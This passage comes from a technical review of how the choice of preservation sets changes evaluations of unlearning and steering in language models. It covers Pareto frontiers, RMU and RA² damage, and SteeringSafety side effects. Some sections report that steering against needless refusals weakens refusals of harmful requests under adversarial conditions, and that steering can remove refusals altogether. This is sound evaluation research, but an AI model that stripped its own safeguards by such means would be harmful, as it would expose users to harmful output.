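|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.825 | 0.83 |
| Method 2 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.915 | 0.67 |
| Method 3 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.00 |

Method 2 has the larger mean area, but after rescaling, its deficit of 0.02 on the first benchmark counts for twice as much as its lead of 0.20 on the second. The result also depends on the weakest method, because without method 3 the other two would tie after rescaling.

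Hypervolume may depend more on a method's best model than on the variety of its models. Hwang and Lim compare gradient ascent with random labeling, which trains the model on the target images with random labels. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, gradient ascent came closer to the retrained model (a distance of 11.1 against 12.2) but had the smaller hypervolume (79.9 against 82.6). They conclude that one good solution does not show a method's overall usefulness. But the hypervolume of a single model is the product of its scores, and multiplying the four average scores they list for each method's best model gives about 76 for gradient ascent and 77 for random labeling. Most of the hypervolume therefore comes from one model, and that model alone puts the two methods in the same order. The gap of 2.7 in hypervolume is also smaller than gradient ascent's standard deviation of 3.7 across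 the ten image classes.

Redundant keep sets distort hypervolume much as they distort a mean. With one set of each kind, the boxes of P and Q have volumes of 0.376 and 0.439, so Q leads. If the evaluator adds a second general-ability set with the same results as the first, the volumes become 0.372 and 0.342, so P leads.

### What an added keep set can change

Adding that second general-ability set does not change the frontier. If two sets give identical results, an intervention that does at least as well as another on one set also does at least as well on the other, so no dominance relation changes. This is an advantage over the aggregate scores, several of which moved P ahead of Q as benchmarks were added.

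Adding a keep set never removes a result from the frontier, except when results tie, and it may add results that were previously dominated. Suppose that a is on the frontier and that no other result has exactly the same values on all the old axes. For some result b to dominate a after the set is added, b would have to be at least as good as a on every old axis and, since the two are not identical there, better on at least one. But then b would have dominated a before the set was added, and a would not have been on the frontier. If two frontier results tie on all the old axes, the one that does worse on the new set drops off the frontier.

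For example, suppose a fourth intervention S has T = 0.90 and a retention of 0.70 on all three sets. Q dominates it. If the evaluator adds a fluency set on which S retains 0.98 and Q retains 0.93, Q no longer dominates S. P and R don't dominate S either, because they retain only 0.40 and 0.56 on the adjacent set, where S retains 0.70, so S is now on the Pareto front.

Other summaries respond differently. The minimum over k + 1 sets can't exceed the minimum over the first k, so a new set lowers it or leaves it unchanged. A mean can go either way, because with equal weights

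new mean − old mean = (Rₖ₊₁ − old mean) / (k + 1).

A second general-ability set would raise P's mean from 0.78 to 0.83 and leave its minimum at 0.40.

Developers can exploit the frontier's growth, because a method only has to beat its rivals on one keep set to appear on the frontier. Adding sets therefore makes it easier to claim that a method is "Pareto-optimal" and harder to claim that it dominates another. If an intervention dominates its rival on two keep sets and still does so on ten, the claim is better supported, because it could have failed on any of the eight added sets.

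### How quickly the frontier fills up

With enough axes, almost every result is the best compromise under some set of priorities. Suppose 20 results have random values, independent across results and axes, with no ties.

| Axes | Expected number on the frontier | Share of the 20 results |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6 | 18% |
| 3 | 7.3 | 36% |
| 4 | 11.0 | 55% |
| 5 | 14.2 | 71% |

To derive these numbers, sort the results from best to worst on one axis. Only the j − 1 results ahead of the one in place j can dominate it. Whether they do depends on the other d − 1 axes, where the result must be on the frontier of the first j. Because the axes are independent, each of those j results is equally likely to be there. If E(n, d) is the expected frontier size for n results on d axes, then

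E(n, d) = E(1, d − 1)/1 + E(2, d − 1)/2 + … + E(n, d − 1)/n,

with E(n, 1) = 1. For two axes this is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/20 ≈ 3.6.

An evaluation with one target and four keep sets has five axes, so even independent random results would mostly be on the Pareto frontier. Real results are not independent. In a strength sweep, a larger target effect usually comes with lower retention, which makes the frontier larger, but scores on different keep sets often rise and fall together, which makes it smaller.

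The second tendency can be very strong. Shan, Ai and Ren (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards*, looked for frontiers among whole language models, using votes from people who compared pairs of anonymous answers. Of 35 models rated on five kinds of task, only three were on the frontier. If the values had been independent, about 21 would have been. The frontier had five of eight models on nine kinds of search question, and three of 12 on eight kinds of image question. Independent values would have left nearly all the models on the frontier in both cases. A generally stronger model tends to do better on every kind of task, which keeps weaker models off the frontier. Interventions on the same model lack this large common advantage, so their frontiers will probably include a larger share of the candidates.

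Shan and colleagues remove a model only if another is strictly better on every axis. The definition used here also removes a model that ties with a rival on some axes and is worse on the rest. Their rule therefore leaves at least as many models on the frontier, which makes the small numbers more striking.

### How noise hides dominance

Sampling error also puts interventions on the frontier that are actually dominated. Suppose one intervention truly beats another by two points of accuracy on every keep set, and both have the same T. If each set has 250 paired questions, and exactly one of the two models is correct on 10% of them, the standard error of each difference is √(0.10/250) = 0.02. The better intervention then has an 84% chance of coming out ahead on any given set, but it has to come out ahead on all of them to dominate.

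| Keep sets | Chance that the dominance shows, 250 questions per set | Questions per set for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 680 |
| 3 | 60% | 1,130 |
| 5 | 42% | 1,340 |
| 10 | 18% | 1,650 |

With ten sets, the worse intervention stays on the measured frontier more than four times out of five. An evaluation would need about 16,500 questions in total to have a 95% chance of showing that it is worse, compared with 680 for a single set.

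Shan and colleagues prove a more general result of this kind. For K models on d axes, the number of comparisons needed to find the whole frontier with an error probability of at most δ grows roughly as

(d · K / Δ²) · log(1/δ),

leaving out smaller logarithmic factors. Δ is the smallest gap that decides whether a model belongs on the frontier. Twice as many axes need about twice as many comparisons, and half the gap needs four times as many. No method can do much better in the worst case. Imagine that one model leads all the others by Δ on every axis. If any other model were actually ahead on just one axis, it would belong on the frontier, so a reliable procedure has to rule out d × (K − 1) such possibilities.

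The algorithm stops testing models once their status is clear. On the three collections of votes, it needed 4 to 17 times fewer comparisons than the same procedure without early stopping, and both always found the correct frontier. The proofs cover votes between pairs of models, so the formula is only a guide for keep sets. But evaluators can borrow the idea by writing more questions for the sets on which dominance is still in doubt. They should fix the stopping rule beforehand, since otherwise they could stop as soon as their preferred method was ahead.

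### Ways to narrow a large frontier

The evaluator can match the target effect by comparing the retentions of different methods at the same T, as with P, Q and R. This removes one axis and prevents a weak intervention from staying on the Pareto front just because it did little. Shkabrii and colleagues do this on bioS, a test in which a model should forget invented people's occupations but remember their university majors. PINT and RMU both reduced accuracy on occupations to nearly the 12.5% expected from guessing. The model still answered 97% of the questions about majors correctly after PINT but only 19% after RMU, down from 99% before unlearning.

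Matching requires results near the chosen level. In the mathematics experiment, a straight line between the two settings on either side of T = 0.90 gives a retention of about 0.22 on the other MATH problems. No tested model had this result, and the true value could be very different because the curve is so steep, so another run would be better than interpolation. Khan and colleagues report only one operating point per method, so their methods can't be matched. Readers can't tell how well SELU would have preserved the keep data if its developers had reduced its leakage from 93% to GraphSU's 47%.

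The outcome may also depend on how the evaluator measures T. One benchmark that Shkabrii and colleagues used, MUSE-News, tests whether models can forget news articles. When the test was whether the model could still answer questions about the articles, every method lost at least a third of its utility before it matched a retrained model. When the test was word-for-word reproduction, PINT kept 91% of its utility at the matched level, gradient ascent 83% and RMU 68%. The ranking of methods can also change as T rises, so comparing them at two or three matched levels is safer than comparing them at one.

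Floors remove results that are unacceptable whatever their other merits. Unlike dominance, they become stricter as sets are added, because each new set is another chance to fail. Their weakness is that a small change in the floor can change which intervention wins. If general ability decides among the interventions that pass, P wins with a floor of up to 0.40 on every set, R with one above 0.40 and up to 0.56, and Q with one above 0.56 and up to 0.75. Noise can also make it unclear whether an intervention passes. With 100 previously correct questions, R's 0.56 on the adjacent set has a standard error of 0.05, so its one-sided 95% lower bound is 0.48. Showing that R meets the floor of 0.50 would take about 190 such questions.

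Dominance with a margin removes results that remain only because of trivial advantages. Result a dominates result b with margin m if a is at most m worse on every axis and more than m better on at least one. Each axis can have its own margin. In Khan and colleagues' task of removing everything about a person, the version without related examples leaked 96.3% with a perplexity of 4.40, while the AltPO method leaked 97.2% with a perplexity of 1.30. A margin of one point of leakage would let AltPO dominate, which seems right, since hardly anyone would accept more than three times the perplexity for 0.9 points less leakage.

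Wide margins lead to contradictions. With m = 0.10, Q dominates R because Q is 0.09 worse on two sets and 0.19 better on the adjacent one, so P and Q remain. With m = 0.12, R also dominates P, and only Q is left. But Q does not dominate P at this margin, because Q is 0.20 and 0.21 worse on two sets. P is excluded only because of R, which is itself excluded. Margins should therefore stay small compared with the differences that matter to users.

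Comparing results by their scores on their worst sets gives a complete ranking, with Q first, but a trivial difference in those scores can decide the order. For example, (0.75, 0.75, 0.75) would rank above (0.74, 1.00, 1.00), though few users would prefer it.

Groups that disagree about the exact weights can use ranges of weights if they agree on limits. If everyone gives the adjacent set at least 40% of the weight, Q has the highest weighted arithmetic mean, and if everyone gives it 30% or less, P does. Between 30% and 40%, the winner may depend on the exact weights, and the evaluator can report that.

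| Remedy | What remains of P, Q and R | Effect of an added keep set | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched target effect | P, Q and R | More results may survive | Needs results at the same T |
| Floor of 0.50 on every set | Q and R | Fewer results may pass | A small change in the floor can change the choice |
| Dominance with a margin of 0.10 | P and Q | More results may survive | Wide margins lead to contradictions |
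| Worst set | Q | The score falls or stays the same | Ignores all other sets |
| Adjacent weight of at least 40% | Q | Depends on the new weights | Can never select R |

An evaluator can combine several of these. Matching comes first, because the retentions are hard to compare without it. Floors fixed in advance then remove ruined models, and a small margin removes near-duplicates. The report should list every retention for the remaining interventions so that users can apply their own weights. With a floor of 0.50, the museum would still choose Q, but the bank would have to switch from P to R, which lowers its retention of general ability from 0.99 to 0.87. If the bank's customers never ask about space shuttles, the floor on the adjacent set causes this loss without benefiting them.

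## How far has the choice of sets changed findings about unlearning?

P, Q and R are hypothetical, so they show only that the choice of preservation sets could change a verdict. Researchers have also tested real unlearning methods on preservation sets that the original evaluations left out. The new sets usually revealed more damage than the original ones, and in some cases they changed which method performed best.

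### Target and keep material in the same prompt

Most benchmarks use separate questions for the target and keep sets. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) reviewed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 in *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* and found this structure in 82% of them. A method can do well on such a benchmark merely by telling the two sets of questions apart. They demonstrated this on TOFU, a benchmark about fictitious authors, with a simple filter that replaces the model's answer with a refusal if a target author's full name appears in the question or the answer. Although the underlying model had unlearned nothing, the filter blocked at least 99.7% of the target questions and made no errors on the keep questions.

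They then tested a mixed prompt, which combines one target question and one keep question. In their example, the model has to name an author born in Astana, whom it should have forgotten, and one born in Accra, whom it should remember. A model retrained without the target authors got the first answer wrong and the second right. A model trained to prefer refusals answered neither question. ECO, which uses a classifier to detect target questions, answered both correctly.

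When Thaker and colleagues asked the keep questions alone, refusal training and ECO both scored higher than plain gradient ascent. When they added a target question to the prompt, both methods did much worse, mostly because the models refused the whole prompt, while gradient ascent's score barely changed. An evaluator who tested the sets separately would therefore have overrated refusal training and ECO and missed an advantage of gradient ascent, which usually looks weak.

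The group's other main experiment concerned RMU, the method that pushes activations on target texts in a random direction. RMU had a reputation for removing dangerous knowledge with almost no loss of other knowledge, because its overall MMLU score was only one point below the original model's. But the developers of WMDP had already published scores for single subjects, which showed larger losses in some subjects. The last column of the table gives the ratio above chance, calculated from those scores.

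| MMLU questions | Original Zephyr-7B | After RMU | Ratio above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All subjects | 58.1% | 57.1% | 0.97 |
| College computer science | 50.0% | 49.0% | 0.96 |
| College biology | 68.1% | 63.2% | 0.89 |
| Computer security | 65.0% | 45.0% | 0.50 |
| Virology | 52.4% | 25.9% | 0.03 |

The overall score hides the loss of nearly all measurable knowledge of virology, because virology is a small part of MMLU.

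Thaker and colleagues then replaced one randomly chosen wrong option in each MMLU question with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that is frequent in the unlearning texts. They dropped questions containing "not" or "except", for which the new option might have been correct. The original model generally did better on the changed questions, presumably because the new option was easy to rule out. RMU's accuracy over all subjects fell by 28% (apparently percentage points, since they describe the result as near-random). RMU-LAT, a version with added adversarial training that should make the removal harder to undo, did worse than chance in every category they tested. The finding that RMU preserves general ability therefore held only for questions without a term from the topic being unlearned.

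### A ranking that depends on context

Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *RA²*, compared the same two methods by putting a WMDP question in front of each MMLU question and scoring only the answer to the MMLU question. RMU-LAT scored higher than RMU on plain MMLU (57.5% against 56.4%) but lower with the WMDP question in front (24.6% against 29.4%). Guessing would give 25%. The next table gives averages over ten training runs, which differ from these figures by at most 0.1 points. It also includes a second model and RA², the alternative method that Ling and colleagues propose.

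| Model and method | WMDP biology (lower is better) | Plain MMLU | MMLU after a WMDP question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β, original | 63.7% | 58.1% | 55.9% |
| RMU | 28.6% | 56.5% | 29.5% |
| RMU-LAT | 30.6% | 57.5% | 24.5% |
| RA² | 29.8% | 56.6% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 76.2% | 72.9% | 73.0% |
| RMU | 36.3% | 57.3% | 44.5% |
| RMU-LAT | 31.9% | 58.6% | 46.9% |
| RA² | 31.0% | 66.6% | 50.6% |

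On MMLU alone, all three unlearning methods kept at least 95% of Zephyr's score above chance. When a WMDP question came before the MMLU question, RA² kept 56%, RMU kept 15% and RMU-LAT kept none. The extra question barely affected either original model's score, so a confusing prompt can't explain the losses.

RMU-LAT also trailed RMU on Zephyr when the target-related content was inside the MMLU question (46.7% against 52.6%) and when the prompt opened with a short cue related to the dangerous material (42.3% against 50.2%). On Qwen3-8B, the other model, RMU-LAT stayed ahead of RMU on all these tests, so the reversal occurred only on Zephyr.

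The damage can be obvious to users. Ling and colleagues asked the RMU model which pigment makes plants green, and it answered chlorophyll. After they added a preface with words such as "biosecurity", it wrote "This is a saaaa".

Ling and colleagues attribute this to where the activations end up. RMU moves the activations on target texts away from their original positions without controlling where they land, so the later layers may receive activations they can't use. RA² instead pulls them toward the nearest activations from ordinary texts. To test the explanation, Ling and colleagues reversed the direction of the pull and changed nothing else. Accuracy on WMDP biology was almost the same with attraction (29.3%) and repulsion (29.5%). Repulsion was slightly better on plain MMLU (57.1% against 56.6%) but far worse on MMLU after a WMDP question (24.0% against 43.0%). A developer who tuned the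 method on plain MMLU would therefore have wrongly picked repulsion.

Since Ling and colleagues chose tests that suit their own method, other researchers should confirm how large RA²'s lead is. The comparison between RMU and RMU-LAT is more trustworthy, because both methods compete with RA² and because Thaker and colleagues had already found RMU-LAT more fragile than RMU on Zephyr, using a different change to the questions.

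### Does sentence form matter more than topic?

Unlike the context tests, which keep the question and change what surrounds it, neighbor sets use different questions that resemble the target in some way. It isn't obvious which kind of resemblance matters most. Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, made a model forget ten well-known people and measured the damage on three neighbor sets.

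- The domain set has 150 questions about people in the same professions as the targets.
- The entity set has 182 questions about people whose Wikipedia pages link to a target's page and are linked from it.
- The syntactic set has 212 questions with the same sentence form as target questions, about unrelated people and things.

For the syntactic set, a language model first replaced names, dates and titles in the target questions with a placeholder, so that "When was Stephen King born?" became "When was X born?". Chang and Lee then compared the masked questions using

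similarity = 1 − (edits needed to turn one into the other) / (length of the longer one).

An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character. The researchers grouped target questions with a similarity of at least 0.75, kept groups of three or more, and filled the shared form with new names. Questions in the other two sets could have a similarity of at most 0.4 to the target questions, to keep sentence form from affecting those results. The original Llama-3-8B-Instruct model had to answer every question correctly.

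Chang and Lee tuned four methods to a similar level of forgetting and scored the answers by averaging four measures, including word overlap and the probability of the correct answer. They repeated the test on TOFU, where the entity set has no equivalent and each of the other two sets has 34 questions. The table shows retention calculated from their scores.

| Method | Real people: entity | Real people: domain | Real people: syntactic | TOFU: domain | TOFU: syntactic |
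|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| NPO | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Training on "I don't know" | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| DPO with refusals | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.58 |

For real people, every method did the most damage to questions with the same sentence form. This contradicted the common assumption in earlier work that the closest people or topics suffer most. Testing gradient ascent only on the entity and domain sets would have shown a loss of about 43%, but the loss on the syntactic set was 51%. The order of the two weakest methods also depends on the set, since DPO did better than "I don't know" training on the domain set but worse on the other two. These differences are small compared with the overall damage, which was at least 42% for all four methods on every set.

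Chang and Lee conclude that sentence form may matter more than topic or links between people, and write that the syntactic set lost more on TOFU too. But in their TOFU scores, the domain set lost more with three of the methods and the same amount with NPO. The smaller differences could be noise, since each set has only 34 questions, but none of these results suggests that sentence form matters more.

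Even for real people, it is unclear whether sentence form is the cause. Two questions of the form "When was X born?" also ask for the same kind of fact, so a method that damages the model's memory for birth dates would produce the same pattern. When Chang and Lee paraphrased the questions, the gap persisted, which they take as a sign that the model also reacts to related meaning. But after gradient ascent, the paraphrased syntactic questions scored 0.310 and the paraphrased questions of other forms scored 0.313. The relative loss was larger for the syntactic questions (56% against 49%) mainly because they had started higher, at 0.702 against 0.617.

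A further test compared questions of the same form about people, companies, creative works, fictional characters and products. After gradient ascent, retention was 0.49 for people and 0.16 for companies, even though all the targets were people. If topic mattered most, retention should have been lowest for people, so this is probably the best evidence that topic alone does not determine the damage. However, Chang and Lee did not compare these with company questions of other forms, so knowledge about companies may be more fragile whatever the form. Their table also gives the same score for gradient ascent and NPO in each of the four nonhuman categories, which looks like a copying error.

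### Closeness inside the model

Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, measured closeness by the model's own activations, without sorting questions by topic or form. Let h be the activations for a keep question before the main unlearning step, μ the average for the target questions, and Σ their covariance, which describes how they vary around that average. The distance is

d = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)).

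Xu and colleagues measured how far each keep question was from the target questions, giving less weight to differences in directions where the target questions themselves vary widely. They found that after unlearning, the word overlap between new and original answers fell more for keep questions closer to the target.

An evaluator can calculate this distance in advance and look for damage where it is most likely. In one part of Xu and colleagues' data, distances changed by an average of only 1.1% during training, and the order of the questions hardly changed. But they show the relation between distance and damage only in a plot, to motivate their own method, which trains more on nearby keep questions. They chose this distance over two others because it best separated target questions from keep questions, which doesn't mean it best predicts damage.

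Their finding is compatible with Chang and Lee's result for real people, because activations reflect both a question's subject and its wording. Two questions that begin "When was" may be close in activation space because of their form. Xu and colleagues report no comparison that holds sentence form constant, and Chang and Lee did not measure distance in activation space. A better test would compare questions that share the target's form with questions that don't, all at equal distance from the target. If the same-form questions still lost more, form would have an effect separate from distance. If the gap disappeared, distance could explain it.

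Which neighbor set is harmed most may also depend on the target. In the NPO experiment on the Challenger disaster, performance fell more on shuttle facts than on questions of the same form. There is therefore no reliable rule for choosing a single neighbor set, and it is safer to include one set that shares the target's topic and another that shares its form.

### Methods that look localized until an adjacent set is added

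Ataee and Triantafillou looked for collateral changes in the weights. Their framework, TRIAGE, uses the values Fᵢ introduced earlier, which measure how sensitive the model's loss on a set of texts is to each weight. They calculate the list F of these values before and after unlearning, and report the relative change

shift = 100% × ‖F_before − F_after‖ / ‖F_before‖,

where ‖·‖ is the length of the list as a vector. If an intervention is selective, the shift should be large for target texts and small for all others.

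Of the 12 unlearning methods tested on Llama-3.1-8B with WMDP, three changed almost nothing. Four caused large shifts on generic Wikipedia text, so a conventional evaluation would have caught them. The table shows the other five, with the relative fall in accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

| Method | Shift, target | Shift, adjacent | Shift, generic | Accuracy loss, target | Accuracy loss, adjacent |
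|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 7.05% | 6.04% | 0.24% | 48.4% | 27.9% |
| Adaptive-RMU | 6.43% | 6.62% | 0.50% | 53.9% | 49.2% |
| NPO | 6.06% | 12.24% | 1.85% | 29.4% | 16.4% |
| SimNPO | 6.56% | 11.62% | 2.20% | 32.0% | 22.9% |
| DPO | 7.60% | 17.82% | 0.22% | 9.3% | 6.6% |

RMU and its variant Adaptive-RMU look well localized when tested only on target and generic texts. Their shifts on the target are about 29 and 13 times as large as on generic text, and perplexity on generic text does not change. But their shifts on adjacent texts, which here cover general biology and computing, are nearly as large as on the target. Of the five methods that look localized without an adjacent set, only RMU has a larger shift on the target than on adjacent texts.

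Even RMU's advantage is uncertain. Ataee and Triantafillou classify it as partly localized and Adaptive-RMU as mainly collateral, but both methods' gaps are smaller than the margin of error on the adjacent shift. RMU's gap is 1.0 points against a margin of about 1.2, and Adaptive-RMU's is −0.2 against about 1.1. The accuracy figures separate the methods more clearly. Both removed similar shares of the target score, but Adaptive-RMU lost almost half its accuracy on adjacent subjects, while RMU lost a little over a quarter.

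The shift in F poorly predicts lost accuracy. Across all 12 methods, the gap between target and adjacent shifts was essentially uncorrelated with the corresponding gap in accuracy (r = −0.13). DPO had by far the largest adjacent shift in the table and the smallest accuracy loss. Ataee and Triantafillou acknowledge that the shift may have no consequences for behavior, or that the accuracy test may miss real damage. DPO's perplexity on adjacent texts rose by a factor of about 10²⁸, which suggests that the test did miss some damage. The model could still choose the right option but assigned almost no probability to ordinary sentences on the same subjects.

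The findings also change with the model and the benchmark. RMU barely affected Qwen3-32B, was partly localized in two Llama models, and shifted adjacent texts at least as much as the target in Zephyr-7B-β. On Llama-3.1-8B, NPO shifted adjacent texts twice as much as the target on WMDP. But on MUSE-Books it shifted the target by 13.29% and the adjacent text by 0.03%, although the two texts are close in meaning. A claim about whether NPO is selective therefore makes sense only if it specifies the target and the adjacent set.

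### Are adjacent sets unfairly hard?

In all these studies, the sets that revealed more damage shared something with the target, such as a name, a technical term, a sentence form or a field of science. A likely reason is that unlearning trains a model to change its output whenever signs of the target appear, even if the question is about something else. A keep set without those signs can't detect this. The extra losses could be real damage or an unavoidable part of forgetting.

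An adjacent set is unfair if a perfect intervention would have to fail it. The MMLU questions with changed options or added context can't be unfair in this way, because their correct answers don't depend on the removed knowledge. The evidence is even better for the paired TOFU questions, since the retrained model could answer the keep question while failing the target question.

The neighbor sets are more open to this objection. Chang and Lee illustrate their entity set with a question about Emma Watson's first lead role, in an example where J. K. Rowling is a target. The answer is Harry Potter, and the role would not exist without Rowling, so by the counterfactual test used for the Challenger crew, this fact belongs to the target. Such questions probably had little effect on the overall result, because three of the four methods did about as well on the entity set as on the domain set.

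Thaker and colleagues raise a broader problem with RWKU, a benchmark for forgetting famous people. It requires low accuracy on the target person and high accuracy on that person's neighbors, but does not specify which data the model should forget. The benchmark's baseline methods did not do well on both. Thaker and colleagues leave open whether any method could, but warn that such goals may be impossible to reach. A low score on these neighbors could therefore reflect the benchmark's design as much as a weakness in the method.

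At least part of the loss in the context tests is avoidable. On Zephyr, RA² suppressed WMDP biology about as well as RMU and RMU-LAT, but on MMLU questions that followed a WMDP question, it scored 13 points higher than RMU and 18 points higher than RMU-LAT. It still scored 14 points below the original model, and nobody knows whether a better method could close that gap.

RMU lowers Zephyr's score by about 26 points on prompts that mix ordinary questions with target-related material. How much this matters to a particular user depends on how common these prompts are, which none of these studies measured. If such prompts make up 1% of a company's traffic, the expected loss is about 0.3 correct answers per 100 questions, compared with about eight for a biology course where they make up 30%. Some operators might want a model to stop helping after a dangerous question, but they would presumably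 want a clear refusal rather than garbled text.

RMU's loss in virology is harder to judge, because some knowledge of virology may be part of the target. A retrained model would help here too. Ling and colleagues used a suitable pair of language models from a project called Deep Ignorance, one trained on unfiltered data and the other on the same data without biology texts that have dangerous uses. If the filtered model knows about as much textbook virology as the unfiltered one, RMU's fall from 52.4% to 25.9% is almost entirely damage, but if it knows much less, part of that fall was requested.

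## How far has it changed findings about steering, fine-tuning and robot control?

Unlearning studies mostly check whether the model keeps its other knowledge. Studies of steering, fine-tuning and robot control often need to check whether it keeps another behavior, which can be nearly the opposite of the target. For example, a model that should ignore misleading hints should still benefit from good ones.

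### Steering against needless refusals

In their case study of overrefusal, Goyal and Daumé compared five ways of finding the steering direction on four open models. Difference in means subtracts average activations, a linear probe uses the weights of a classifier, and a supervised vector is trained on compliant answers. ReFT-r1 combines a probe with that kind of training, and partial orthogonalization removes the part of the direction that also governs genuine refusals. The other four methods also had a safeguard for genuine refusals, since their training examples included refusals of harmful requests.

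The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Safety is one minus the harmfulness score that a classifier gives to the model's answers to harmful requests. The first row shows the original scores, and the other rows show the changes from them.

| Method | Harmless requests answered | MMLU | Safety, plain requests | Safety, adversarial conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.55 |
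| Difference in means | +0.08 | −0.07 | −0.04 | −0.28 |
| Linear probe | +0.10 | 0.00 | −0.10 | −0.30 |
| Supervised vector | +0.04 | −0.08 | +0.01 | −0.19 |
| ReFT-r1 | +0.05 | +0.03 | −0.03 | −0.23 |
| Partial orthogonalization | +0.09 | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.25 |

An evaluator who tested difference in means only on plain requests would find a retention of 0.96. Under adversarial conditions, it is 0.49. (When Goyal and Daumé write that robustness in this model fell by 35% to 55%, they mean relative to the original 0.55.)

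The other models show the same pattern. Across all 20 combinations of model and method, safety on plain requests changed by −0.01 on average and rose in nine cases. Safety under adversarial conditions fell in all 20, by 0.16 on average. In Gemma-2-2B, every method raised safety on plain requests by 0.04 and lowered it under adversarial conditions by 0.10 to 0.16. The adversarial set is also fair in the sense used for adjacent sets, because a perfect intervention would leave these refusals unchanged.

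The added set changed the conclusion about steering much more than the ranking of methods. On Llama-3.1-8B, the methods rank in the same order on both safety sets, apart from a tie on plain requests. That order is nearly the reverse of their ranking by gains on harmless requests, so the methods that did the least damage were mostly those that gained the least. Among the three methods with gains of 0.08 to 0.10, losses on adversarial requests differ by only 0.05, which is weak evidence that any of them is more selective.

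General-ability sets are still necessary too. The supervised vector had the smallest adversarial loss of all 20 combinations on Qwen-2.5-7B, at 0.05, and it raised safety on plain requests by 0.05. But MMLU accuracy fell from 0.62 to 0.33, leaving about a fifth of its original margin above chance, and GSM8K accuracy fell from 0.19 to 0.02. A model that writes badly can look safe because it gives few usable answers to harmful requests. It can also appear to succeed on the target behavior, because the compliance measure counts any response without a refusal phrase as compliance.

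Goyal and Daumé offer an explanation for the adversarial losses. In the models' activations, harmful requests under adversarial conditions lie close to harmless ones, so a push toward answering harmless requests also affects the harmful ones. They show this closeness in a two-dimensional projection, which supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

### How SteeringSafety measures side effects

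Steering can damage behaviors other than refusal. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) combined 18 datasets in *SteeringSafety* to look for a wider range of side effects. They applied five steering methods to three models, each time aiming to remove refusals, reduce hallucination (false or unsupported statements) or reduce bias. They included removing refusals, a harmful aim, to measure how easily steering can disable a safeguard.

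For each dataset, let y be the score before steering and y′ the score after it, both between 0 and 1. The two main measures are

effectiveness = average of (y′ − y) / (1 − y) over the target datasets,

entanglement = √(average of (y′ − y)² over all other datasets).

An effectiveness of 0.5 means that steering closed half the gap between the original score and a perfect one. Siu and colleagues used raw changes for entanglement because dividing by very different baselines could make a trivial change look enormous.

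Squaring gives large changes extra weight. Suppose there are 16 other datasets. If one score falls by 12 points and the rest stay the same, entanglement is √(144/16) = 3 points. It is also 3 points if all 16 scores change by 3. The average absolute change would be 0.75 in the first example and 3 in the second. Entanglement is therefore more sensitive than the average absolute change to concentrated damage, but very different side effects can still produce the same value.

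Entanglement also counts improvements as side effects. Siu and colleagues therefore split the squared entanglement into a harmful and a beneficial part, leaving out political views, for which neither direction is better. Of 990 changes, 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero. The harmful changes were larger and made up 84.3% of the squared total. The main exception was how removing refusals affected honesty and factual accuracy, where 70% of the squared change was improvement.

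The table gives entanglement in percentage points, combined over methods and models. Moral judgment here excludes political views.

| Preserved behavior | Removing refusals | Reducing hallucination | Reducing bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Honesty and factual accuracy | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Moral judgment | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Social behaviors | 12.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |

When steering was used to remove refusals, social behaviors such as flattering users and trying to prolong a conversation changed about 14 times as much as reasoning did. When steering targeted hallucination, moral judgment changed most. Testing only reasoning would have revealed almost no side effects.

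Some of the smaller values could be noise, because squaring prevents random rises and falls from canceling out. Each social behavior has about 110 test prompts. If steering changed 10% of the judgments, equally often for better and for worse, the typical entanglement would be √(0.10/110) ≈ 0.03, or three points, even with no real loss. The 4.2 and 3.7 points in the last row are therefore weak evidence of damage, but 12.9 is far too large to be this kind of noise. A language model scored these behaviors and agreed only moderately well with people, so Siu and colleagues treat the results as indicative trends.

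### Same aim, different damage

Two methods with the same aim can have different side effects. CAA adds a difference-in-means direction to a model's activations, while PCA adds the direction along which the activations vary most. In Llama-3.1-8B, both substantially reduced unsupported answers to factual questions, but PCA made the model more faithful to texts supplied in the prompt and CAA made it less so. An evaluator who checked only factual questions and reasoning could have judged the two methods equally selective.

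Steering against hallucination also shifted political views by anywhere from 25% to the right to 28% to the left, depending on the model. Even closely related behaviors can change in opposite directions. In Qwen-2.5-7B, some conditional interventions, which steer only when a prompt's activations resemble the target, reduced stereotyped answers but made the model more likely to agree with toxic statements about the same kinds of groups.

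Conditional steering often reduced the side effects. For removing refusals, it was as effective as steering chosen without regard to side effects, with much lower entanglement. It worked less well for bias because the test prompts were too similar to ordinary instructions for the condition to separate them. In Llama-3.1-8B, conditional steering against hallucination still weakened refusals, increased bias and worsened moral judgment.

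Siu and colleagues also divide effectiveness by entanglement. This ratio helps find methods with few side effects per unit of gain, but like similar ratios, it rewards small interventions. For bias, LAT, which adds directions at several layers, had the best ratio on Gemma-2-2B (7.05) and Qwen-2.5-7B (8.37). Yet no successful bias intervention closed even 20% of the gap to a perfect score. DIM, which removes a direction from the activations, closed more than half the gap when used to remove refusals from Qwen-2.5-7B, but its ratio was only 4.62.

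The absolute numbers behind LAT's high ratio of 8.37 are small. For one of the two kinds of bias, the best and worst of the five methods on Qwen-2.5-7B differed by about six answers out of roughly 180 in the validation data. The final ratios come from a larger test set, but readers can't tell from the ratio alone how little the target behavior changed. LAT also had the worst ratio of the five methods for bias on Llama-3.1-8B, at 1.42.

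### Narrow fine-tuning and general alignment

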